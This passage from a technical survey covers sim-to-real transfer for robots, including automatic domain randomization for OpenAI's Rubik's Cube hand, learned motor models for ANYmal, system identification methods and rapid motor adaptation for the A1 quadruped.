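$$\mathcal{H} = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\ln\big(\phi_i^H-\phi_i^L\big)$$

The entropy is measured in nats per dimension. It is 0 when every range has a width of 1 and negative when the ranges are narrower. Doubling every width adds $\ln 2$, or about 0.69.

The test in step 4 is fairly lenient. A policy can average 20 targets even if it drops the block early in many episodes, so a wide range does not guarantee reliable performance at its edges. The program also deliberately sets only one parameter at a time to its limit, so it rarely tests the policy with several parameters at extreme values.

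### Results with the block

Akkaya and colleagues tested the method on the block task, again with ten real trials per policy and at most 50 targets per trial. The simulated scores are averages over 500 trials. The small, medium and large policies are snapshots of an ADR policy at successive points in training. XL and XXL come from longer training with more computing power.

| Policy | Training time | Entropy | Mean in simulation | Mean on the real hand | Median on the real hand |
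|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 policy, original result | not given | not given | 43.4 | 18.8 | 13 |
| 2018 policy, run again in 2019 | not given | not given | 33.8 | 4.0 | 2 |
| Manual ranges | 13.8 days | at most −0.348 | 42.5 | 2.7 | 1 |
| ADR, small | 0.6 days | −0.881 | 21.0 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| ADR, medium | 4.4 days | −0.135 | 34.4 | 3.2 | 2 |
| ADR, large | 13.8 days | 0.126 | 40.5 | 13.3 | 11.5 |
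| ADR, XL | not given | 0.305 | 45.0 | 16.0 | 12.5 |
| ADR, XXL | not given | 0.393 | 46.7 | 32.0 | 42 |

The manual policy and the large ADR policy had the same training time, network and settings, so they give the fairest comparison. The manual policy scored slightly higher in simulation but reached only a fifth as many targets on the real hand. The simulated test favoured the manual policy because it drew simulators from manual ranges much like those the policy had trained on.

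Manually tuned ranges can work poorly after a hardware change, as happened with the 2018 policy. Between the two projects, the team added rubber to the fingertips, changed pulleys and altered the motors' torque limits. The same network then fell from 18.8 targets to 4.0. Akkaya and colleagues say the new manual policy failed because they had not retuned the manual ranges for the modified hand. With equal training, ADR did not beat the 2018 result of 18.8 either. Its main advantage in this comparison was that nobody had to retune the ranges after the hand changed.

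The XXL policy beat the original result, but its trials varied widely. It reached all 50 targets in four trials and stopped at 13 or fewer in four others. Its ranges were on average about 3.6 times as wide as the small policy's, but it had also trained for far longer, so the table doesn't show how much each contributed to its performance.

The performance gap alone is again a poor guide to how well a policy works on the real hand. The large policy does far better there than the small one, but its gap is wider, at 27.2 targets compared with 19.6.

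In a separate experiment, run only in simulation, the researchers took the ranges from four stages of ADR training and trained new policies from scratch on each set. These policies learned more slowly than the one whose ranges widened gradually, and those trained on the widest ranges took longest.

### Results with the Rubik's Cube

Solving a Rubik's Cube with a real robot hand was much harder than solving it in simulation. According to OpenAI's *Solving Rubik's Cube with a robot hand* (2019), the team solved it with a simulated hand in July 2017, two months after starting. They did not solve it with the real hand until October 2019.

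An existing program, Kociemba's algorithm, worked out the moves needed to solve the Rubik's Cube, and the neural network carried them out. The top face was the easiest to turn, so for each move the hand flipped the cube, if necessary, to bring the required face to the top, then rotated that face by 90 degrees. The simulated cube had 26 separate pieces. The team rounded the pieces' edges after finding that perfectly square ones jammed too easily.

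In most tests, the cameras located the cube and sensors inside it measured the angles of its faces. The team had modified a commercial Bluetooth cube to improve its angle resolution from 90 degrees to about 5. For the vision-only test, they used an ordinary cube with a corner cut out of each centre sticker, so that the camera images showed how far each face had turned.

Each trial started with a solved cube, and the hand had to apply a fixed scramble of 26 rotations and 17 flips. Applying the scramble is as hard as solving it, because both need the same kinds of movement. A half scramble meant completing 22 of the 43 steps.

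| Policy | Face angles from | Mean steps completed | Half scramble | Full scramble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual ranges | sensors | 1.8 | 0% | 0% |
| ADR, same training as manual | sensors | 3.8 | 0% | 0% |
| ADR, XL | sensors | 17.8 | 30% | 10% |
| ADR, XXL | sensors | 26.8 | 60% | 20% |
| ADR, XXL | cameras | 12.8 | 20% | 0% |

Each percentage comes from ten trials, so the 20% for full scrambles means two successes. The true rate could plausibly be from about 3% to 56%. One of the failed trials ended after 42 steps, one short of the full scramble.

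Small error rates also add up over long sequences. If every step had the same independent chance of success, a 20% chance of completing all 43 steps would require about 96% reliability per step, and a 90% chance would require about 99.8%.

The XXL policy accumulated about 13,000 years of simulated practice. The team trained it for several months on 64 GPUs and more than 29,000 CPU cores, and changed the simulator and the network during that time. A policy trained with ADR for two weeks at a quarter of that scale did only slightly better than one trained with manually chosen randomization ranges, and it never completed half a scramble.

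### Locating the cube in camera images

A separate network estimated the cube's position and orientation from three cameras. The researchers trained it on rendered images, once with randomized lighting, colours, materials and camera positions, and once without.

| Training images | Orientation error, simulated | Orientation error, real | Position error, simulated | Position error, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
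| Randomized | 6.52° | 7.81° | 2.6 mm | 6.5 mm |
| Not randomized | 3.95° | 128.83° | 3.0 mm | 69.4 mm |

Without randomization, the network estimated orientation more accurately in simulation, but on real images it did no better than random guessing, which would be off by about 126.5 degrees on average. An engineer who compared only the simulated orientation errors would have chosen the network trained without randomization.

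Choosing the visual randomization ranges automatically made much less difference than randomizing at all. With similar training time, ADR reduced the real-world orientation error only from 7.81 degrees with hand-chosen ranges to 7.48 degrees.

### Evidence that the network identifies its surroundings

The hand's policy had an LSTM memory, and its weights stayed fixed after training. Akkaya and colleagues suspected that the policy had learned to infer the physics of the hand and cube from its first few movements. They reasoned that ADR produces too many different simulators for a network of limited size to memorize a solution for each. They call this emergent meta-learning because the network was not explicitly rewarded for estimating physical parameters. Engineers can also train a separate module for this kind of online adaptation, as a later section describes for a walking robot.

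The researchers looked for this behaviour in 10,000 simulated trials, in which the policy only had to flip the cube. The first flip took about 1.6 seconds longer than later ones, which settled at around 4 seconds. Part of that delay came from the cube's random starting position. The researchers therefore also interfered after the 10th and 30th flips, when the hand already held the cube well, in one of three ways:

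- Erasing the network's memory made the next flips slower, and the policy then recovered its speed.
- Redrawing the physical parameters also slowed it temporarily and caused more failures than erasing the memory. The policy was probably still making movements suited to the old physics.
- Disabling a random joint sharply increased failures, which then declined over many flips. The policy never quite caught up with trials in which the joint had been disabled from the start.

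Average speed could improve even without learning, because trials in difficult simulators fail early and leave only those in easier ones. The researchers therefore measured speed only in trials that completed all 50 flips.

They also examined the policy's memory directly by training a small second network to read its internal state and predict whether a parameter was above or below average. At the start of a trial, the predictions were close to random. As the hand handled the cube, accuracy for the cube's size rose above 80%, while accuracy for its mass stayed between 50% and 60%. The researchers suggest that the policy mainly stores information useful for the task, since size affects the difficulty of turning a face more than mass does.

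This second test shows that the memory contains information about size, but not that the policy uses it. Erasing the memory gives better evidence that it does, although this also removes other information, such as how fast the cube is moving. Together, the tests are good evidence that the policy adapts in simulation.

The evidence from the real hand is less direct. In 2018, the policy with memory reached four times as many targets as the one without. The 2019 policy seemed more likely to drop the cube early in a trial or after struggling with one face, but the researchers did not measure this. They also filmed the hand working in a rubber glove, with fingers tied together, and while someone poked the cube with a toy giraffe. The hand still completed several moves in each case, but they reported no success rates.

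### Calibration and repairs

ADR still required domain knowledge, although OpenAI wrote that it "removes the need for domain knowledge". Engineers had to choose which parameters to vary, model effects that the physics engine lacked, and measure the hand. In 2018, Andrychowicz and colleagues fitted 264 parameters to a few minutes of recorded finger movements and found that randomization worked best when the ranges were centred on realistic values.

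For the 2019 project, the team noticed that the two outer joints of each finger bent differently on the real hand than in simulation. On the real hand, the joint nearer the palm bends first. The engineers added a simulated tendon and pulleys to reproduce this, then refitted the parameters. They tested the change on a simplified cube with only two movable parts. Over ten trials each on the real hand, the policy from the old simulator averaged 4.8 face rotations and the policy from the new one averaged 14.3. The average roughly tripled, which is about the same proportional improvement as that from the rerun of the 2018 block policy to the large ADR policy.

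To cover effects that nobody had modeled, Akkaya and colleagues added disturbances from a second neural network with random weights, which they redrew for every episode. If $a$ is the policy's action and $a'$ is the random network's output, the simulated hand carried out

$$(1-\alpha)\,a + \alpha\,a'$$

and ADR adjusted the range of $\alpha$. Random networks also pushed and twisted the cube. In transfers between simulators, they worked better than an opponent trained to make the policy fail. The researchers think variety mattered more than the strength of the disturbance. Such disturbances may make a policy more tolerant of unknown errors, but they can't reproduce a specific missing effect such as a screw hole.

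Hardware failures slowed both projects. In 2018, the wrist joint that carries the most weight broke most often. Repairs frequently changed how the hand behaved, so the researchers had to record some results at different times on a slightly different machine. For the cube project, they enlarged a wrist pulley, which more than tripled the life of its tendon, and added new tensioners, which made the finger tendons last roughly five to ten times longer. They also set the motors' torque limits manually because their automatic methods were worse at preventing damage.

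### The dispute over OpenAI's announcement

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus publicly called OpenAI's announcement misleading. According to Design News, his main criticism was that the hand relied on an existing algorithm to solve the cube. A reader could easily have missed this, because OpenAI opens the announcement by saying it trained neural networks to solve the cube, and only later names Kociemba's algorithm, whose role it explains in a footnote.

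Others considered the algorithm a side issue. The Next Web argued that a robot hand with general skills is a much greater achievement than aligning a cube's colours. MIT Technology Review's *A robot hand taught itself to solve a Rubik’s Cube* quotes the MIT roboticist Leslie Kaelbling, who was "kind of amazed" that the 2018 system had worked.

Irpan (2019), who had worked on Google's grasping robots, agreed that using a solver made the manipulation no easier, but he was more troubled by the sensors inside the cube. The announcement gives success rates of 60% and 20% without explaining that they depended on those sensors. With cameras alone, the rates were 20% and 0%. This omission matters more than the solver for judging transfer, because sensing the cube was part of the robot's task.

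Irpan also doubted that ADR deserved most of the credit. He pointed to the careful modeling of the hand and cube, and especially to the gain from simulating the tendons. In his view, randomization replaces some engineering time with computing time, and works only if the simulator is already reasonably accurate. The block results show a large benefit from ADR when nobody retunes the manual ranges, but engineers had already calibrated the simulator.

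Irpan thought that rich simulators and enormous computing power might eventually be enough, or that randomization might remain a first step before training on real data.

### Robot hands in 2026

Researchers still use automatic domain randomization (ADR) for robot hands. *EigenDEXplore* (2026) applies it to a hand that repeatedly turns a large cube, and uses human hand postures to guide the policy's exploration. After two billion simulated frames, the policy reached an average of 12.3 targets in a row in simulation, with a randomization level of −0.5 nats per dimension. That level is not directly comparable with OpenAI's because the two projects randomize different parameters.

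Zero-shot transfer to real hands now covers a wider range of tasks, including force-controlled gripping with ByteDance's hand, described earlier. Failures are still common. DexSim2Real beat ordinary randomization on a real hand but still failed in more than one attempt in five.

Published success rates are hard to compare because the hands, objects and time limits differ. OpenAI's block experiments remain useful because they include simulated and real scores on the same task. Even the best policy reached about a third fewer targets on the real hand than in simulation.

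## ANYmal: measuring the motors

OpenAI's engineers improved their simulated hand by noticing how the real tendons bent the fingers and adding that mechanism to the simulator. This works only if someone can write the mechanism down. In *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots* (2019), Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues recorded the real motors of the quadruped ANYmal for a few minutes, fitted a small neural network to the recording, and used that network as the simulated motor. Policies trained this way broke the robot's speed record and got it back on its feet after falls, while those trained with an idealized motor fell before completing a single step.

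### The motor network

Each of ANYmal's 12 joints contains an electric motor, a gearbox and a spring. The policy sends a target angle, and software in the joint converts it into a desired torque, then a current, then voltages. The motor turns the gears, the gears deflect the spring, and the spring moves the leg. Every stage adds delay, and the robot can't measure some of the quantities in between. An earlier hand-built model of these motors had nearly a hundred parameters.

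The rest of the robot is easier to simulate, because its stiff links and good bearings behave much like the rigid bodies in a physics engine. Hwangbo and colleagues therefore kept ordinary physics for the body and replaced only the motors. Let $e$ be the position error (the target angle minus the actual angle) and $v$ the joint's velocity. An ideal motor would instantly deliver the torque that the software requests:

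$$\tau_{\text{ideal}} = 50\,e_t - 0.1\,v_t$$

The network instead predicts the torque from the current error and velocity and their values 10 and 20 milliseconds earlier:

$$\hat{\tau}_t = g\big(e_t,\ e_{t-10\,\text{ms}},\ e_{t-20\,\text{ms}},\ v_t,\ v_{t-10\,\text{ms}},\ v_{t-20\,\text{ms}}\big)$$

The earlier values matter because the same error can correspond to different torques, depending on whether the motor has had time to respond. The network $g$ has three hidden layers of 32 units and about 2,400 parameters.

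The researchers collected data by pushing the robot around by hand while a simple controller moved its feet up and down in sine waves of 5 to 10 centimetres, at 1 to 25 cycles per second. They recorded all 12 motors 400 times a second, which produced over a million samples in less than four minutes. They used about 90% of the samples for fitting and the rest for checking. The table shows the average error in predicted torque, in newton metres, for joints that can deliver up to 40.

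| Test data | Learned network | Ideal motor |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out part of the recording | 0.74 | 3.55 |
| Real robot walking with a trained policy | 0.97 | 5.74 |

The complete simulator ran about a thousand times faster than real time on one desktop computer. Training a walking policy took four hours, and training a policy to get up after a fall took eleven.

### Results on the robot

Hwangbo and colleagues also trained policies with the ideal motor model and with a hand-built model that contained the motor's actual control code. They spent more than a week tuning the hand-built model's delays and friction. On the real robot, both policies made the legs shake violently, and ANYmal fell at once. The rest of the training was identical, including randomized masses, centres of mass and joint positions, so randomizing the body did not make up for an inaccurate motor model. But they did not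 try randomizing the ideal motor's delay and strength, so the experiment doesn't show that measuring the motors was the only solution.

With the learned motor model, ANYmal reached 1.5 metres per second, compared with 1.58 in simulation and a previous record of 1.2 on the same robot. A second policy followed changing commands for speed and direction. Over 30 seconds of random commands, its average velocity error was 0.14 metres per second, while the best existing controller had an error of 0.23 and used about a quarter more mechanical power.

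To train the robot to get up, the researchers dropped it in simulation from one metre with its joints at random angles and used the positions it landed in as starting points. The resulting policy worked on its first attempt on hardware. After the researchers relaxed a limit on joint speed, it righted the robot from all nine positions they tried, including one almost upside down.

The policies kept working for more than three months, while the researchers changed the weight of the robot's equipment by about two kilograms and installed a drive with a spring three times as stiff. The simulated motors therefore did not have to match the real ones exactly, and realistic delays may have mattered more than precise torques.

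The method needs torque measurements, which ANYmal gets from its springs but many robots lack. It also assumes that the motors don't affect one another, which may be false for hydraulic legs that share a pressure supply. Engineers are still improving motor models to make quadrupeds faster, as in *Extending the Speed Limit of Quadrupedal Locomotion via Refined Actuator Modeling* (2026).

### How system identification works

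Fitting the motor network is a form of system identification. In the more usual form, the equations are known and only a few parameters $\theta$, such as masses and friction coefficients, are missing. Engineers record states $s_t$ and actions $a_t$ on the real system, then search for the values with which the simulator $f$ best predicts each next state:

$$\hat{\theta} = \arg\min_{\theta} \sum_t \big\| s_{t+1} - f(s_t, a_t; \theta) \big\|^2$$

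The recorded motions have to excite the parameters, meaning that different values must produce visibly different motion. Suppose a joint needs a torque of $\tau = I\dot{v} + bv$, where $I$ is inertia and $b$ is friction. At constant speed $\dot{v}$ is zero, so the recording determines $b$, but every value of $I$ fits equally well. In a sine-wave motion, the ratio of peak acceleration to peak speed grows with frequency, so slow waves mainly reveal friction and fast ones mainly reveal inertia. This is why Hwangbo and colleagues used such a wide range of frequencies. With too narrow a range, the simulated robot oscillated unnaturally even during training.

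Two parameters can also have similar effects, so an error in one can hide an error in the other. Engineers therefore check the fitted model on motion they did not use for fitting, ideally including motion produced by the trained policy, which may move the robot in new ways. The motor network's error was 31% higher on the policy's motion than on the held-out part of the network's own recording. If no parameter values predict held-out motion well, engineers can add a residual model, as a later section describes for racing drones.

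### Fitting the randomization range to real runs

System identification normally produces a single value for each parameter. Some methods use real data to fit a whole distribution instead, and then train the policy on simulators drawn from it. Chebotar, Handa and colleagues (2018), in *Closing the Sim-to-Real Loop*, introduced one called SimOpt. It starts from a rough guess of the distribution and repeats these steps:

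1. Train a policy on simulators drawn from the current distribution.
2. Run the policy on the real robot three times and record what happens.
3. Run the same policy in thousands of simulators with different parameters.
4. Shift the distribution toward the parameters whose simulated runs look most like the real ones, but limit the size of the shift, because the policy has only trained on the old distribution.

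In one test, a robot arm had to swing a peg hanging from a soft rope into a tilted hole. With the initial distribution, the robot missed the hole. After two rounds, it succeeded in 90% of 20 trials, although the researchers had never measured the rope's stiffness directly. In a second test, another arm had to open a drawer, but it gripped the handle badly and its fingers slid open. After one round, it opened the drawer in all 20 trials.

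Starting with a wide range would have worked less well. The policy learned to open the drawer when the simulated cabinet's position varied with a standard deviation of 2 centimetres, but at 10 centimetres it learned only to reach for the handle. SimOpt started with a narrow range and moved it, reaching a cabinet 15 centimetres away in three rounds and one 22 centimetres away in five. For the peg task, a very wide range included many simulators that were impossible to solve because the peg was larger than the hole or the rope was too short.

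SimOpt needs the robot again in every round, and early policies may be unsafe to run. Tiboni, Arndt and Kyrki (2022), in *DROPO*, used one recording made in advance, which could come from a person guiding the arm by hand. Their method sets the simulator to a recorded state, applies the recorded action under many sampled parameter values, and obtains a cloud of possible next states with mean $\bar{s}$ and covariance $\Sigma$. It then adjusts the mean and spread of each parameter to make the real next state $s$ as likely as possible, by maximizing the sum over the recording of

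$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\Big[\log\det\Sigma + (s-\bar{s})^\top \Sigma^{-1}(s-\bar{s})\Big]$$

Minimizing squared error on a fixed recording would not produce a useful range of parameter values. The average error over many values can never be lower than the error of the best single value, so the fitted distribution shrinks to a point. Suppose the same push moves a box 1 centimetre once and 3 centimetres another time. Least squares predicts 2 centimetres, and any spread around 2 adds error. Maximizing likelihood instead gives a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, which covers both outcomes.

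The user must also decide how much of the variation to treat as sensor noise. If this allowance is too small, the method widens the parameter ranges to fit the noise. If it is too large, the ranges shrink to points and the method becomes ordinary system identification.

Tiboni and colleagues tested whether the method could compensate for an error it could not correct directly. They made the torso of a simulated one-legged hopper 1 kilogram too light and let the method adjust only the other three masses. No single set of values reproduced the recording, so the method shifted the three masses and widened their ranges. Policies trained on these ranges did almost as well as policies trained with the correct torso, while policies from a least-squares method did much worse. Like the wrong body mass in the EPOpt experiments, this is a mild modeling error.

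A real robot arm had to push a box loaded with steel bolts on one side. Using 13 seconds of hand-guided motion, the method produced policies that pushed the box more accurately than the alternatives, in the best case to within 2 centimetres of the target. Tiboni and colleagues credit the combination of identification and randomization, but their fitted ranges give little support for this because they were all tiny. The standard deviation of the box's mass, for example, was only about a tenth of a gram. The advantage over the least-squares method probably came from different central estimates. One of these, the offset of the centre of mass in one direction, was at the edge of the permitted values.

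### Learned action corrections for humanoids

All these methods require engineers to list the parameters that might be wrong. In *ASAP*, Gao, Xiao and colleagues (2025) avoided such a list by learning a correction to the robot's actions. They trained policies in simulation to make the Unitree G1, a humanoid with 23 controlled joints, imitate human athletes from video. These policies worked on the real robot, but the motions were poor.

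The researchers recorded the real runs with motion-capture cameras and the robot's own sensors, then replayed the recorded actions in the simulator, where the robot moved differently. Next, they used reinforcement learning to train a second network, $\pi^\Delta$, which adds a small change to each action. Its reward is highest when the simulated robot ends up in the recorded real state. With this network fixed, the simulator becomes

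$$s_{t+1} = f\big(s_t,\ a_t + \pi^{\Delta}(s_t, a_t)\big)$$

The original policy then continues training in the corrected simulator, and the researchers put it back on the robot without the correction. If a real motor delivers only 80% of the effort that the same command produces in simulation, the second network learns to reduce simulated commands by 20%, and the policy learns to command 25% more to compensate. The real motor is already weaker, so applying the correction on the robot would reduce its effort twice.

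The G1 could then jump 1.5 metres, jump with a half turn in the air, and perform a basketball player's fadeaway shot. Gao, Xiao and colleagues report lower tracking errors than with system identification, domain randomization or a learned correction to the simulated state. Changing the action also keeps the simulated motion physically consistent, since the physics engine still computes the result. But it can reproduce only real effects that another action would have caused. For example, changing the motor commands cannot imitate a sideways gust of wind on a robot in mid-air.

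### Whether quadrupeds need randomization

Most projects both measure and randomize, but there is dispute over which deserves more effort. In *Sim-to-Real* (2018), Tan, Zhang and colleagues studied this with Minitaur, a small quadruped with eight motors. They took the robot apart, weighed each piece, and measured the delay by sending a motor a brief pulse and timing the reported movement. The delay was 3 milliseconds for the motor controller and usually 15 to 19 milliseconds for the neural network. They also found that the motors' torque levelled off at high currents. When the simulator assumed that torque was proportional to current, the real robot often sank to the ground or could not lift its feet.

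The researchers then trained trotting policies in three ways and ran the best three from each group on the robot three times. Policies trained in the original simulator did badly on hardware, with or without random pushes during training. When the researchers kept the pushes and added the measured motor model and delay, real and simulated performance were similar. *Policy Transfer with Strategy Optimization* (2018) reported a related result in simulation. Its policy was trained with 25 randomized parameters but with the proportional motor model, and it sank to the ground when tested with the more accurate one.

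Randomization did help once the simulator was good. Tan and colleagues set the ranges from their measurements plus small safety margins, with wider ranges for quantities they had only estimated or that change over time, such as battery voltage. The best results came from combining randomization with a policy that observed only the body's tilt and rotation. All nine runs covered more than three metres without a fall. However, the average score across the simulated test conditions was lower, and Tan and colleagues advise using randomization only when necessary.

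Xie, Da and colleagues (2020), in *Dynamics Randomization Revisited*, went further and left it out. Their policies for Laikago, another quadruped, walked, trotted and paced on the real robot with no randomized physics. An earlier project had failed to transfer similar gaits to the same type of robot without adapting them on hardware, so Xie and colleagues looked for the difference. They found two design choices that mattered:

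- Their policy received an estimate of the body's velocity. Without it, the pacing robot often fell sideways.
- Their joints were soft. An error of 0.1 radians produced 4 newton metres of torque, compared with 16 in a stiffer version they built for comparison. In the stiff version, a foot that touched the ground slightly late could kick backward.

Policies without the velocity estimate or with stiff joints failed on the robot, even when trained with randomized mass, inertia, joint stiffness and delay. For the original design, randomization reduced the top trotting speed from 1.1 to 0.9 metres per second. Randomization did help with delay. Policies trained without randomization failed when the delay exceeded 17 milliseconds, while one trained with random delays of up to 20 milliseconds tolerated 32, in simulation and on the robot.

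These results conflict with the work on ANYmal and Minitaur less than they seem to. Laikago's delay was under 4 milliseconds, so its policies had a wide margin without any special training, whereas Minitaur's delay alone would have used up most of that margin. Xie and colleagues note that ANYmal needed a better motor model. They tested only one policy per gait on hardware, and the simulator was wrong about some limits. The simulated robot could climb slopes of 11 to 13 degrees, but the real one managed only 4. Xie and colleagues expect larger gaps between simulation and hardware for running and jumping.

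### A pendulum with two unknown numbers

Robot experiments rarely separate the benefit of measuring from the benefit of randomizing, because each project changes many things at once. *How Should a Simulation-to-Reality Transfer Budget Be Spent?* (Rizvi and Tomar, 2026) separated the two by using a second simulator in place of the real system. The task was to control a pendulum whose true mass and length were 2.0 and 1.5, and the engineer's initial guess was 1.0 for both. The researchers varied how many noisy test runs, or rollouts, the engineer could record on the "real" pendulum, and how widely training randomized the two values around the resulting estimate. They trained ten policies for each combination. The return is a negative cost, so values closer to zero are better.

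| Rollouts measured | Values used in training | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | initial guess | −771 |
| 0 | whole plausible range, 0.3 to 3.0 for each | −749 |
| 5 | estimate | about −420 |
| 10 | estimate | −344 |
| 50 | estimate | −337 |

Ten rollouts gave nearly all the benefit. Randomizing over the full range did no better than the wrong initial guess, within the margin of error, even though the range contained the true values. Once the engineer had any data, adding randomization around the estimate never helped, and the widest randomization lowered the return by 165 to 198 points. The estimates did not have to be precise. After 50 rollouts, their combined error was still 0.64, compared with 1.12 for the initial guess.

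The ordering held for other pendulums and noise levels, with some differences in degree. With twice the sensor noise, the estimates kept improving for closer to 50 rollouts. Randomization did help when there was no data and the true pendulum was much heavier and longer than the guess.

Rizvi and Tomar limit their conclusion to cases like this one, with two unknown parameters and a simulator whose equations contain the true system. Under those conditions, measurement is almost certain to work, and there is no missing friction, gear play or delay for randomization to compensate for. They cite work that favours randomization or task-specific tuning when no parameter values can make the simulator match reality. They also acknowledge that the policies with the widest ranges may have needed more training.

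Tiboni and colleagues found the opposite in a simulated box-pushing test, where randomly chosen ranges beat a least-squares point estimate. But the box's mass and friction changed from run to run, so no single estimate could be right. Measurement works best for quantities that stay fixed, such as the length of a leg, and randomization for those that vary or that nobody can measure, such as the friction of an unfamiliar floor. The pendulum study also did not test policies with a memory, like the one that controlled OpenAI's robot hand, which can estimate such quantities while they run.

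## Rapid motor adaptation: a quadruped that infers its dynamics while walking

A robot can estimate its load and the floor's friction while it walks, because the same command moves its legs differently under a heavy load or on a slippery surface. In *RMA*, Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021) trained a small quadruped to do this from half a second of its own motion. They called the method rapid motor adaptation. Training took place entirely in a simulator without soft ground, but the real robot could walk on sand, mud and foam.

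### Acting with a hidden parameter

A policy that receives only the current sensor readings has to respond the same way on every floor that produces those readings. In the earlier two-floor example, policy A scored 100 at a friction of 0.9 and 20 at 0.5, while policy B scored 80 on both. Suppose a third policy, C, scores 60 at 0.9 and 90 at 0.5. Without memory, B is the best compromise. A policy with memory could walk like B for the first tenth of a run, infer the friction, and then walk like A if it is 0.9 or like C if it is 0.5. If the score builds up evenly over the run, this policy would score 98 at 0.9 and 89 at 0.5.

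Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*, describe randomized training in these terms. Since the policy does not observe the parameter $\xi$, the best policy generally depends on the history $h_t$ of states and actions. By Bayes' rule, the history changes the probability of each value:

$$p(\xi\mid h_t)\;\propto\; p(\xi)\prod_{i<t} T_\xi(s_{i+1}\mid s_i,a_i)$$

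Here $T_\xi$ gives the probability of each next state in the simulator with parameter $\xi$. Suppose both floors are equally likely at first, and a foot slips on 60% of steps on the slippery floor and 5% of steps on the other. One slip raises the probability of the slippery floor from 50% to 92%, and a second raises it to 99%.

Chen and colleagues compare the best policy under domain randomization with the best policy for the real system. If there are finitely many simulators, all distinguishable, the total performance gap between them over $H$ steps grows no faster than $\log^3 H$, so the average gap per step shrinks toward zero. The proof assumes that one of the simulators matches reality and that the robot can get from any state to any other in a bounded expected time.

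Neural policies learn to map recent motion directly to information useful for choosing actions, without calculating these probabilities. The inference is explicit if the network estimates physical values such as friction, and implicit if it produces internal numbers with no assigned physical meaning.

### Training and running RMA

Kumar and colleagues used the A1, a relatively cheap 12-kilogram quadruped from the company Unitree, without a camera. In the first phase of training, the simulator supplied 17 pieces of privileged information, $e_t$: the payload's mass and position, the strength of each of the 12 motors, the friction, and the local height of the terrain. An encoder $\mu$ compressed these into eight numbers, $z_t$, for the base policy $\pi$:

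$$z_t=\mu(e_t), \qquad a_t=\pi(x_t,\,a_{t-1},\,z_t)$$

The state $x_t$ contains joint positions and velocities, the body's tilt, and which feet touch the ground. Reinforcement learning trained the encoder and the policy together, so the encoder learned to pass on information that helped the policy earn reward.

The real robot cannot measure $e_t$, so the second phase trained an adaptation module $\phi$ to estimate the encoding from the last 50 states and actions:

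$$\hat{z}_t=\phi(x_{t-50:t-1},\,a_{t-50:t-1}), \qquad \text{loss}=\|\hat{z}_t-z_t\|^2$$

In simulation, the researchers ran the policy with the module's own estimates, which were almost random at first, and trained the module to predict the correct encodings. The module therefore also learned from the stumbles that its errors caused. If the policy had always used the correct encodings, the module would have learned only from smooth walking. The two phases took 24 hours and 3 hours on a desktop computer.

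On the robot, the base policy runs 100 times a second and the adaptation module 10 times a second. The policy uses the module's latest estimate, which is usually good enough because loads and floors change more slowly than leg positions. Kumar and colleagues also tried a single network that took the whole history as input. It produced an unnatural gait in simulation and could have run only 10 times a second on the robot's computer.

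Kumar told UC Tech News, in *New AI Strategy Enables Robots to Rapidly Adapt to Real-world Environments*, that the robot "learns this adaptation entirely by interacting with its surroundings". That interaction took place in simulation. The networks' weights stay fixed on the real robot while the estimate $\hat{z}_t$ changes.

### Trials on the A1

Indoors, the researchers compared RMA with the manufacturer's controller and with the base policy without its adaptation module. They ran five trials per method, or two if a method failed badly. RMA crossed a mattress and uneven foam every time and stepped down 15 centimetres in 80% of trials. It also carried up to 12 kilograms with a high success rate, although payloads in training had not exceeded 6 kilograms. The manufacturer's controller began to sag at 8 kilograms. Without the adaptation module, the robot rarely fell under heavier loads, but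 it also did not move forward.

Outdoors, the robot never failed on sand, mud or dirt. It succeeded in 70% of its runs down the steps of a hiking trail and 80% over piles of cement and pebbles.

In another test, the robot crossed an oily plastic sheet with plastic wrapped around its feet and succeeded in 90% of runs. In a recording of one run, two of the eight estimated numbers changed when its feet began to slip. The robot then regained roughly its earlier rhythm with somewhat higher knee torque, while the two numbers stayed at their new levels. The same thing happened when someone threw a 5-kilogram bag onto its back. These recordings show that the estimate responds to changed conditions, but the trials without the module are better evidence that the response helps.

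### Explicit estimates and encodings

An earlier method, *Preparing for the Unknown* (Yu, Tan and colleagues, 2017), estimated the physical values themselves. It used a "universal policy" that received the true values in training, and a second network that estimated those values from three time steps of motion. The first estimator worked poorly because it had learned only from runs in which the policy received correct values. Adding runs in which the policy used the estimator's own mistaken estimates fixed this, and RMA does the same.

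Yu and colleagues tested the method only in simulation, with at most four unknown values. A one-legged hopper crossed a patch of different friction about as well with estimated friction as with the true value, and sometimes better. In another test, a cart had to swing up a pole that was longer and heavier than any in training. The policy did much better with the estimates than with the true values, so an estimate can be physically wrong and still lead to a better action. The researchers suggest that the estimator was in effect switching between behaviours that the policy had already learned.

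Kumar and colleagues compared RMA with this explicit method and with a robust policy, which was trained with randomization but had no encoding or history. They ran the comparison only in simulation to avoid damaging the robot. Each result is an average over three trained policies, with 1,000 runs per policy.

| Method | Success | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Robust policy | 62.4% | 1.13 m |
| Explicit estimates of physical values | 56.5% | 1.17 m |
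| RMA without its adaptation module | 52.1% | 1.15 m |
| RMA | 73.5% | 1.34 m |
| Base policy with the correct encoding | 76.2% | 1.35 m |

RMA closes about 80% of the gap in success rate between the robust policy and the policy with the correct encoding. Without its adaptation module, it does worse than the robust policy, so a policy trained to rely on an estimate can perform poorly when the estimate is missing. The simulated conditions changed about once a second on average, which favoured fast adaptation.

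Estimating an encoding can work better than estimating physical values, because different values often produce the same motion. Suppose a robot's recent motion reveals only the sideways force at which its feet slip, which equals the coefficient of friction times the robot's weight. A 100-newton robot on a floor with a coefficient of 0.8 and a 200-newton robot on a floor with a coefficient of 0.4 both slip at 80 newtons. If the two are equally likely, an estimator trained to minimize squared error predicts the averages, 150 newtons and 0.6. These imply a slipping force of 90 newtons, so a policy that relies on them may push with 85 newtons and slip. An encoding that contains only the slipping force avoids this error, because the motion determines that force exactly.

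An explicit estimator also has to predict values that barely affect the best action. RMA's encoder can leave them out, because the reward determines what it learns to keep.

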